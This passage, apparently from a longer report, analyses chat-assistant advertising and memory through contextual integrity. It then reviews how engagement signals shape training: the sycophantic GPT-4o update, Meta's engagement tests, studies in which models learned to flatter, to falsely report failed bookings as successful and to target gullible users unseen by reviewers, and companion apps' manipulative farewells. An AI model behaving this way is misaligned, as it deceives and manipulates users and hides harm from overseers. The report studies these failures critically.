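*Contextual Integrity*, an online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out the current procedure. The evaluator identifies the context, describes the flow using the five parameters and looks for the established norm for such flows. If the flow conforms to the norm, the analysis ends. If it departs from the norm, it is a violation on the face of it, though further reasons may still justify it. The evaluator also has to continue the analysis when no norm covers the flow, which the glossary calls a lacuna.

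In the rest of the procedure, the evaluator asks three questions. The first is who gains and who loses from the new flow, and the second is how it affects wider values such as fairness, freedom and democracy. Both are common in policy arguments. The third, which is distinctive to the theory, is whether the flow helps or hinders the purposes of the context.

Voting shows why the third part is needed. Citizens vote in secret so that nobody can bully or bribe them, while members of a parliament generally vote in the open so that citizens can hold them to account. The type of information is much the same, but the contexts have different purposes and therefore opposite norms. A context's purposes can also justify sharing information against the wishes of the person it is about. A patient with an infectious disease may not want the authorities to know, but health care also exists to stop diseases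 from spreading.

### A symptom and an advertisement

Suppose a man tells a free chat assistant that he has had a burning pain in his chest after meals for two weeks, and asks what it might be. The assistant explains acid reflux and lists the symptoms that would call for seeing a doctor at once. Four days later he asks for a pasta recipe, and an advertisement for antacid tablets appears below the answer. Software run by the assistant's operator selected the advertisement based on the earlier conversation. The tablet maker never saw what he typed and receives only a count of views and clicks.

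The company in this example is imaginary. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads shown in ChatGPT depend partly on the topic of the conversation and on past chats, but they are not allowed to appear near sensitive topics such as health.

| Parameter | When he asks about the pain | When the software chooses the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person worried about a symptom | The same person, now a possible customer |
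| Sender | The same person | The assistant's maker, which kept the conversation |
| Recipient | The maker, as provider of an answer | The maker, as seller of advertising space |
| Information type | A symptom | A likely interest in heartburn remedies |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get an answer | In exchange for a free service, on terms he may not have read |

The promise that "advertisers never see your chats" is true here and gives the user some protection, because nobody at the tablet firm can read about his chest pain or sell the conversation on. But the promise covers only one possible recipient. The maker can still receive the information in a second role, turn it into a different type of information and use it on different terms.

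The company could reasonably reply that no information has flowed, because Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another and the conversation never left the company's computers. But that reply would also excuse a doctor who owns a vitamin shop and sends patients special offers based on what they said in the consulting room. No third party has seen their records, yet most patients would still be angry, because they shared the information for medical care and the doctor used it to sell vitamins.

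Nissenbaum has wavered on whether five parameters are enough. Anupam Datta, a collaborator who helped formalize the theory, urged her to add a sixth for how the information is used, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. One of her reasons was that a company can buy another company to get data that the two could not lawfully have exchanged. Other scholars include the purpose of a flow in the transmission principle, while Kumar and colleagues treat it as part of the context. With a parameter for use, the antacid case is easy, since the use has changed from answering a question to selling something. Without one, an evaluator has to count the company's two roles as two recipients. That seems right when the roles have different interests, but it would be silly to count every department as a separate party.

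The promise can also protect less than it seems to. If a firm's advertisement appears only to people who have mentioned heartburn, anyone who clicks through to the firm's website reveals that they have mentioned it, even though the firm never saw the chat. OpenAI says it is building guardrails against such narrow targeting.

The new flow departs from what the man could expect, so it needs evaluating. The company and the advertiser gain, and the man gets a free assistant and perhaps a product he wants. But a colleague may see the advertisement over his shoulder, and persistent chest pain sometimes needs a doctor rather than a tablet. As for wider values, advertising helps people who can't afford a subscription to use the assistant, which counts in its favour. But it also means that only people who can pay get to discuss their health without anyone selling to them.

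The strongest objection to the advertisement is that it works against the purposes of health care. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or avoid them altogether, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. Someone who expects to see related ads for a week after asking an assistant about chest pain may likewise leave out embarrassing details and so get a worse answer.

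Whether advertising has this effect on chat assistants is an empirical question. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its advertising trial had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But it was keeping advertisements out of health conversations, so the result is little evidence of how advertisements there would affect trust.

On balance the objection stands, and the promise about advertisers does not resolve it. But the objection doesn't apply to every advertisement in an assistant. If the man had asked only for the recipe and seen an offer for a meal kit, the maker would have taken on the same second role, but it is hard to see how that would undermine any purpose of cooking. The theory also allows remedies less drastic than a ban. The maker could exclude symptoms from advertising, base advertisements only on the current conversation, or ask permission before using older ones.

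### Inferences, profiles and memories

The software inferred that the man was interested in heartburn remedies, which he had never said. Nissenbaum's 2019 article is mainly about such inferences, which she compares to a food chain because higher-order information is derived from lower-order information. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchase records to work out which of them were pregnant. Customers who accepted that a shop knew what they had bought were shocked that it had inferred who was pregnant.

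She sets out the usual defence of such practices in three steps. First, the company acquired the lower-order data fairly, in exchange for a service. Second, it now owns the data and may trade it or combine it with other data. Third, a company does not invade anyone's privacy merely by drawing conclusions from data it lawfully holds. If this is right, the relaxed norms for shopping lists also cover the pregnancy inferred from them.

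Nissenbaum replies that this argument confuses what is possible with what is morally defensible. She draws an analogy with the bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. It contained about as much fertiliser as a farmer would need for 12.5 acres of corn, and buying that much would not have raised suspicion. Nobody would defend making the bomb by saying that each ingredient is harmless.

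Restrictions on a product sometimes extend back to its ingredients. American officials proposed registering buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate, and lawmakers restricted the use of Social Security numbers once it was clear how useful they were to identity thieves. Nissenbaum concludes that inferred information must be judged separately, and that the cleverness or accuracy of the inference should not affect that judgment. She does not conclude that information about vitamin purchases must always have the same protection as information about pregnancies.

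A chat assistant with a memory can move up this chain quickly. Suppose a woman asks in March which foods contain folate, in April whether ibuprofen is safe and in May how parental leave works. None of these questions is secret, but an assistant that stores "probably pregnant" holds a different type of information, and its maker has to judge each use of it as a use of pregnancy data. Using it to leave unpasteurised cheese out of a recipe would serve her health, but using it to choose advertisements for prams would need a justification beyond the norms for recipe questions. She could also have been asking for her sister, in which case the stored memory is wrong.

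*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a chatbot's memory harms a user although nobody discloses the sensitive fact. A cancer survivor talks to a chatbot about their fear of the cancer returning. National law does not require them to declare the old diagnosis to insurers. Later, the same chatbot helps them fill in an insurance questionnaire. It does not mention cancer, but it draws on its memory to mention regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

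Each step in this story is lawful, and the applicant switched on the memory and submitted the form. KC and colleagues call the problem contextual migration, in which information legitimately held in one context passes into another with different norms. Reading the draft more carefully would probably not have helped the applicant, because it contained nothing false or obviously damaging, and few people know which innocent phrases an insurer's software will count against them. KC and colleagues recommend that a system store the limits of the original context along with each memory, instead of retrieving whatever seems relevant.

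The theory is harder to apply to raw data at the bottom of the chain. Nissenbaum calls mouse clicks, sensor readings and bare coordinates "data primitives". They mean nothing until someone interprets them, so people have no norms about them. Yet researchers have tried to predict whether someone has an impulsive personality from smartphone signals, including how quickly the person responds to messages. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be what time someone types, how long they hesitate and what they delete. Nissenbaum admits that she has no clear recommendations for such data, but she proposes some principles, including that companies should reveal what they infer and have to show that it does no harm.

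### Objections to the theory

Nissenbaum accepts that contextual integrity is partly conservative, because it measures new practices against established norms. She treats a broken norm as a warning to investigate, and the three-part evaluation can still approve the change. She favors the old norm at first because it probably reflects a compromise between people with different interests.

Critics reply that many norms survive because they suit the powerful. One of Nissenbaum's own examples is the norm that people do not ask their co-workers about their salaries. This norm is polite, but it also helps employers who underpay some of their staff, and it may do little for fairness at work. Nissenbaum hopes that an honest evaluation will expose such cases, and it could expose this one. But an evaluation starts only when a flow of information breaks a norm or falls outside all existing norms, so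 a bad norm that nobody challenges can last a long time.

A second difficulty is that a general-purpose assistant belongs to no single context, so its designers cannot match its protections to one, as the designers of a hospital's software can. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More et al., 2026) reviews 31 papers on protecting what people type into language models and finds that more than three quarters propose a method for all uses at once. All 11 publicly available tools it examines take the same approach. The paper recommends deploying models for specific applications, with protections to suit each.

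People discuss everything with one assistant, but this seems to be a problem more for designers than for the theory. People also discuss everything on the telephone, and those calls still have norms. A conversation about a rash belongs to health care whatever machine carries it. Problems arise when the assistant has to recognise the context by itself, or when its memory pools all the conversations. Separate assistants would help, but users would lose much of the convenience of having one that already has their information.

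Assistants that act for their users make this even harder, because one instruction can trigger actions on several services at once. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the relevant contexts and norms may be difficult to identify in advance, and that researchers disagree on whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory of contextual integrity.

The most serious practical objection is that norms for new technology are unsettled. When no norm exists, evaluators often borrow one from an older practice. Nissenbaum, for example, has compared search engines to public libraries, which guard their readers' borrowing records. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis predicts that if judges had to apply the theory in lawsuits between companies and individuals, its complexity would favour the side with more money and more practice in court.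 In a lawsuit over a chat assistant, the user's lawyer might compare the assistant to a doctor or a librarian, while the company's lawyers might compare it to a search engine, where people are used to advertisements.

By 2019, Nissenbaum had concluded that an evaluator can describe a flow and consider the interests, values and purposes involved without first comparing it to an older practice. This avoids disputes over analogies but leaves more to the evaluator's judgment. Diamantis's criticism is convincing as a warning against courts using the theory as a ready-made legal test. It is much weaker as an argument against using the theory to decide which specific rules to write, and he does not claim that any rival theory would do better.

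While norms are unsettled, companies also have an incentive to settle them by making their own practices familiar. If assistants carry advertisements for ten years, people will come to expect them, and an evaluator who looks only at current expectations will find nothing wrong. Comparing each step of function creep only with the one before has the same problem. An evaluator can avoid it by continuing to ask whether a practice serves the context's purposes, even when it no longer surprises anyone.

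### How surveys measure norms

Researchers try to discover norms with factorial vignette surveys. Participants read many short descriptions of a use of data and rate how appropriate each use is. The researchers vary details such as the recipient and the purpose randomly and independently, so they can estimate how much each one affects the ratings. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, carried out two large studies of this kind, which Nissenbaum cites as evidence that people have a refined sense of all five parameters.

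Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, got a rather different result. They gave 300 American users of ChatGPT 30 vignettes each, in which someone shared the participant's conversations with a hospital, an insurer, a technology company or another organisation. Participants rated the appropriateness of the sharing at 37.6 out of 100 on average. Ratings fell by about 4 points if nobody had told the participant about the data collection, by 2 if identifying details remained and by 1.4 if the conversations were not anonymous. The recipient, the purpose and the topic made no detectable difference.

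This fits poorly with the theory, and the sample was large enough to detect a large effect. Sharing conversations for personalised advertising scored 0.7 points lower than sharing them to improve users' experience with AI, with a margin of error of about ±2.3 points. So an advertising purpose probably lowered the average rating by 3 points at most.

However, Tran and colleagues estimated the average effect of each factor separately, while the theory is mainly about combinations. People might approve of a hospital assessing mental health but disapprove of a hospital personalising advertisements, and these reactions could partly cancel out when averaged. The vignettes also described sharing with outsiders, which participants disliked in nearly any form, so they do not directly test a company's own use of its conversations. On a separate question closer to that case, whether they would let their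 chat history improve product recommendations, participants averaged 46.9 out of 100, which is close to neutral.

People may not have thought much about the company behind the assistant. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people's views on assistants that remember what users tell them, found that participants had detailed norms for the assistant as a recipient of information. Their norms for the platform behind it were sparser and more like general attitudes to institutions. If that is typical, users' expectations offer the least guidance on the flow of information from the assistant to the advertising business.

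*Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) argues that a survey of people's preferences does not by itself establish what the norms are. Many patients might object to a rule that doctors must report certain diseases, but the rule may still be legitimate because it serves public health. Surveys are a good place to start, but someone still has to evaluate whether a rule is legitimate.

### Looser uses of the theory

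Shvartzshnaider and Duddu make this point in a wider criticism of research on language models. They examined nine works that used contextual integrity to test or improve a model's handling of personal information. All nine replaced norms with either laws and policies or somebody's preferences. Eight also treated privacy as something else, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data or sharing as little as possible. None mentioned or carried out the three-part evaluation.

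Laws are a poor stand-in for norms because the two can differ. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that models' answers about whether a flow is appropriate can change when a researcher rewords the question or reorders the options, which none of the nine works fully accounted for.

Some of this dispute is about labels, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu agree that work which borrows only part of the theory can still be useful. *Capable but Careless* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark for AI agents that operate several applications on a computer. It sensibly tests whether an agent shares the information a task requires and withholds information that would be inappropriate in that setting. But because each scenario supplies its own norm, the benchmark can show that an agent is careless but not whether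 its maker's latest use of customers' conversations is acceptable. A company could truthfully report that its model scores well on contextual integrity while its advertising department ignores the theory.

### Changes that involve no new flow

Like purpose limitation, the theory covers only what happens to information, so even a careful evaluator can miss a change in the product itself. Suppose a company that makes an assistant has always counted how many users return each week, and its users know this and don't mind. The company now compares two versions of its model. One only answers the question, while the other ends each answer with a teasing hint about something else it could reveal. More people come back to the second version, so the company releases it.

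The subjects, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle are all the same as last year, so the flow conforms to the norm and the analysis ends. But the man with the chest pain may be worse off than he was with the antacid advertisement if the assistant now keeps him chatting when he should be calling a doctor.

An evaluator could still use the last part of Nissenbaum's procedure on its own and ask whether the new model serves the purposes of health care. That is a good question, but it is about the product rather than privacy, and an evaluator following the procedure from the start would never have reached it. If the company had trained the model on its users' conversations, the evaluator could at least have applied the theory to that new use of their data. But the company could make the same habit-forming model from the reactions of paid testers, without using its users'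 conversations.

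## How user approval and return visits enter a model's training

A company can build a habit-forming assistant without anyone intending to. Users' reactions can influence a model during training, as reward signals, and afterwards, when the company uses A/B tests to choose which candidate to release.

### Mixing approval into the reward

In the earlier example of the business plan, changing the weights turned a win for candour into a win for flattery. To find the tipping point, suppose a company scores each training response for quality and for user approval, both from 0 to 1, and gives approval a weight of w. The total score is:

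(1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a user asks whether her novel is ready to send to publishers. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w in training and quality has weight 1 − w, the candid answer totals 0.9 − 0.4w and the flattering one totals 0.6 + 0.3w. The totals are equal when w is about 0.43, and above that weight training favours flattery.

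Near this threshold, a small change in the recipe reverses the result. At a weight of 0.40, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.72, but at 0.45 the flattering answer does, 0.735 to 0.72. The cause of a problem can also be hard to find when several small changes add up. Suppose the weight starts at 0.20 and three teams each propose a change that happens to raise it by 0.08. Tested alone, each change brings the weight to 0.28, and the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one. Together, the three changes bring it to 0.44, and the flattering answer scores higher.

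The threshold also depends on the question. It equals the quality gap divided by the sum of the quality and approval gaps (here 0.3 / 0.7). If a user insists on a wrong answer to a sum, agreeing might lower quality by 0.8 and raise approval by 0.4, so flattery scores higher only if approval's weight exceeds 0.67. With a poem, the gap in scored quality between honest criticism and praise may be only 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 0.2 if the approval gain is still 0.4. Flattery therefore appears first where quality is hardest to score, and a company that tests its models mainly on maths and code could miss it.

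### Choosing among finished models

Now suppose the company gives approval no weight and trains only for quality. It makes five candidates from slightly different data, and by chance some of them bring back a few more users than others. If their retention rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the highest of the five will on average be about 0.35 points above the mean. If the company releases that candidate, builds the next five from it and repeats the process five times a year, retention rises by about 1.7 points a year, even though the company never trained for it.

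Real gains would probably be smaller, since A/B tests contain some error and a new candidate may not keep all of its predecessor's advantage. Some of the gain may also come from better answers, but a test that counts only return visits can't separate their effect from that of ending every reply with a tempting question. A developer can therefore select models that bring users back without knowing which behaviors are responsible or what else those behaviors do.

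Selection has a weaker effect than training because it involves only a handful of models, while reinforcement learning compares an enormous number of responses. But selection is based on actual return visits, whereas training usually relies on a prediction of what users would like.

Lerman, whose work on functional misalignment concerns the gap between behaviour and goals, recommends combining behavioural data with surveys of people's considered preferences. The maker of an assistant could ask users a week after a conversation whether its advice was good. But far fewer people would answer than would open the app again, so the survey would detect only larger effects.

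### Meta's engagement-trained characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used both methods on the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper gives higher engagement as the goal, so it is not evidence of a hidden change of purpose. But it shows how much these methods can change a real product, with detailed figures that companies rarely publish.

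Paid annotators compared pairs of responses and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained a reward model to predict their choices and used its scores as the main reward. It also trained models to predict what users would do, such as give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. These reactions were noisy, so Meta used only the thumbs-up and next-message predictions, and only to select examples for the model to imitate. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

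Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test of each new model, typically giving it to 10 percent of traffic and the existing model to another 10 percent. Between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models raised engagement. Breadth, roughly how often people came back during the week, rose by as much as 8.8 percent, and depth, the amount of use among those who came, rose by as much as 19.4 percent. The tests also influenced training. When one reinforcement learning method produced 1.52 percent more breadth than another, the team switched to it.

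The exception was version 12, which left breadth unchanged and had 2.9 percent less depth than the model before it. In the reward model's comparisons, its responses had won 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, but only 43.7 percent of the time on conversations from internal testers. Training had produced responses that the reward model rated more highly than people did, including many with too many emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. This is a sensible precaution against faulty predictions of engagement, but it does not protect users from the effects of training for engagement.

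Other qualities moved in both directions. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent of responses to 5.8 percent, which users presumably welcomed. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent, which could mean more warmth or more flattery. Version 7 scored 50.5 percent on a test of difficult mathematics, while the general-purpose Llama model of the same size scored 68.0 percent. Weaker mathematics may not matter in a chatbot people use for company, but the same loss would make a homework assistant worse at its main purpose.

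### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was training on user reactions before the update it had to withdraw. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) of the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one person who worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as "a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

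This is unusually direct evidence that approval and measured ability can diverge. The extra visits may still have been worthwhile, since people can reasonably prefer a clearer or friendlier answer with the same science.

Return visits had also become more important inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week was an important measure of success.

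For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had probably weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. This resembles the example of the three teams, although OpenAI has not published the weights it used. Employees gave the Times a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

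Before launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the HH model and said that it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI has said it then had to choose between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It went with the test results and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

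The A/B test had correctly measured what it was designed to. Each tester judged answers to their own questions, and praise is easy to enjoy in a single conversation. After the launch, people compared screenshots and saw that the model praised everyone the same way, even for terrible ideas.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy, because some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. It acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Times account is less favourable to the company. Three employees said the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries place this before the decision to launch.

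Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed the problem in its own channel but nobody wrote the word in a formal test report. But they suggest different remedies. If nobody had recognised the problem, OpenAI mainly needed a test for sycophancy, which its competitor Anthropic had had since 2022. If the tone team had recognised it, the company already had a warning, and the people making the decision gave it less weight than the numbers. The employees' version seems more likely because it is specific, it comes from three people, and OpenAI admits that it overruled testers who objected.

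The accounts also give different impressions of the rollback. OpenAI said that users now had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". That version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, but it was still a flattering model, so making it the default again for hundreds of millions of people only partly repaired the failure of the rule against sycophancy.

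### The promise to block launches

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality. It would base the decision on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

Blocking low-quality answers works differently from giving quality a weight. In the example of the novel, a high enough weight on approval makes up for any loss of quality. If the company instead rejects every answer that scores below 0.8 for quality, the flattering answer fails however much people like it. But the company still chooses among the candidates that pass, so selection can still favour habits that the tests don't measure.

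GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less flattering. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), sycophantic responses in targeted tests fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5, and excessive agreement fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among subscribers.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 and suddenly removed GPT-4o, the reaction was what Platformer called the largest user backlash in the company's history. Within about a week, OpenAI had restored access to older models. In October, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could have more personality again. That month Turley declared the "Code Orange", with the goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

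In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google, and OpenAI paused several projects to focus on ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* lists advertising among them. In a memo, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including the one-click feedback that had contributed to the April failure. Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now benefit from them. According to Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI should lead LM Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two models' answers.

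OpenAI had a business reason to focus on how the model came across. An employee told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati that in earlier years, every big improvement in the underlying AI had made usage surge. *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* also reports that some staff had noticed a worrying change in how users responded to improvements. If making the model more intelligent no longer brings such surges, a company that needs growth will look for another way to increase usage.

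The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarises a report by The Information that engagement measures were taking precedence in the final stages of training, despite objections from some staff. The article links this to the way ChatGPT often ends an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is weaker evidence than the memo.

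The promise was to block bad launches, not to stop using feedback, so none of this breaks it. Another candidate like HH, one that users prefer and expert testers distrust, would test the promise. None of these reports describes one after May 2025, so the promise is untested.

The evidence from 2026 bears on this only indirectly. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February, over the objections of users who felt attached to it. This shows that the company will sometimes disappoint people who love a model, but the choice was not expensive, since only 0.1 percent of users, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still chose GPT-4o every day. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the sycophancy as bad as ever, while five tests by its own reporter, too few to settle the matter, suggested otherwise.

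### Williams and colleagues: training on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, studied what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the retrained model and repeated the process.

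They tested four kinds of conversation and designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in each:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model came to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error. The model came to state falsely that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
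- Users unsure whether to try something risky gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model came to leave out the dangers.
- In political conversations, the model came to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Within a few rounds, training produced the harmful behaviour that users rewarded. The model had started with almost none of it, apart from some cases of risky advice, and its earlier safety training did not prevent the change.

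The more important result came from a version of the therapy experiment in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. A short background text hinted at whether each user was gullible and dependent or able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else proper advice. Treating the two groups differently does not reduce approval, so feedback from the other 98 percent did not protect the gullible users. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations, each from a different user, would have more than a one in three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

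The remedies did not work well. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

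Williams and colleagues admit that their simulated ratings do not represent most real users and that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a few real people reward harmful answers, which is easy to accept. It is less clear that a real assistant would receive such convenient hints about who those people are. Its memory of users could supply some hints, and OpenAI has said that this memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

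### Moloch's Bargain: competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or articles and tested them on another 1,024. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

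For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters with different biographies, who commented on the messages and voted. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harms.

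These are the results for text feedback, with 50 percent meaning no improvement over the untrained model:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
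| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in the election task also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent of Qwen's statements and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent of Llama's. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common with both models. Of the ten combinations of model and harm, only disinformation in Llama's social media posts decreased.

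The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of Qwen's posts. The relative change is large, but more than 95 percent of the posts still passed the check. Some of the abstract's other comparisons are less exact than they seem. For example, it pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent.

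Qwen's sales results are also hard to describe as a bargain, because misrepresentation rose while its sales barely increased. Some of the rise in misrepresentation may come from retraining itself rather than from what the audience wanted. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate these two causes.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. Again, the trained models won more votes, and misrepresentation and populism increased. But on average, election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The tendency for training to increase harm is therefore fairly robust for exaggerated selling and populist language, but much less so for the other harms.

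When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell or attract engagement.

### From simulated audiences to real products

El and Zou checked one of their results with human participants, who compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the same share as the simulated audience. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can teach a model to write pitches that real people prefer, but it does not show that real customers would reward the deception in the long run. Someone who was promised a silicone watch case can return it when it turns out to be plastic, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish fabrication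 in ways that their simulated users could not.

Companies with large records of user behaviour can build more realistic simulated audiences. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) starts from 636 million actions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. The researchers trained a model on a selection of these records to predict how a particular user would react to a new item, then used its predictions as a source of reward. A company with such a simulator could train a new model for engagement before any real user had seen it. Greater realism would make the results more relevant to real products, but it would also make the method more effective at increasing engagement.

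Simulations are good evidence of what this kind of training can do, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. The harm rates in both studies depend on small models and on audiences the researchers invented, so they aren't reliable estimates for ChatGPT. For real products, the GPT-4o update is better evidence that user approval can push a model towards flattery, and Meta's tests are better evidence of how much engagement a company can gain.

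The 2 percent finding has no confirmed counterpart in a real product. Public complaints led to HH's removal within days in April 2025 because its flattery was obvious to almost everyone, but they would probably not expose behaviour that only one user in fifty sees, especially if those users like it.

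## Companion chatbots and features that keep people talking

A companion chatbot is an app that plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Its stated purpose is company, so a long conversation isn't a sign of a problem, as it might be with a tax question. This makes it hard to tell when a feature no longer helps users and just keeps them talking. A companion that remembers a user's exam and asks how it went is doing what a friend would do, but it can also bring up the exam whenever the user tries to leave, to give them a reason to stay.

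As a rough rule, a feature helps users if they would still want it once they understood how it worked, and it just keeps them talking if it works by getting around a decision they have already made. Goodbyes are useful for telling the two apart because the user has just said they have decided to leave.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections, 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o simulated a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app and judged whether each reply to the farewell was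 emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

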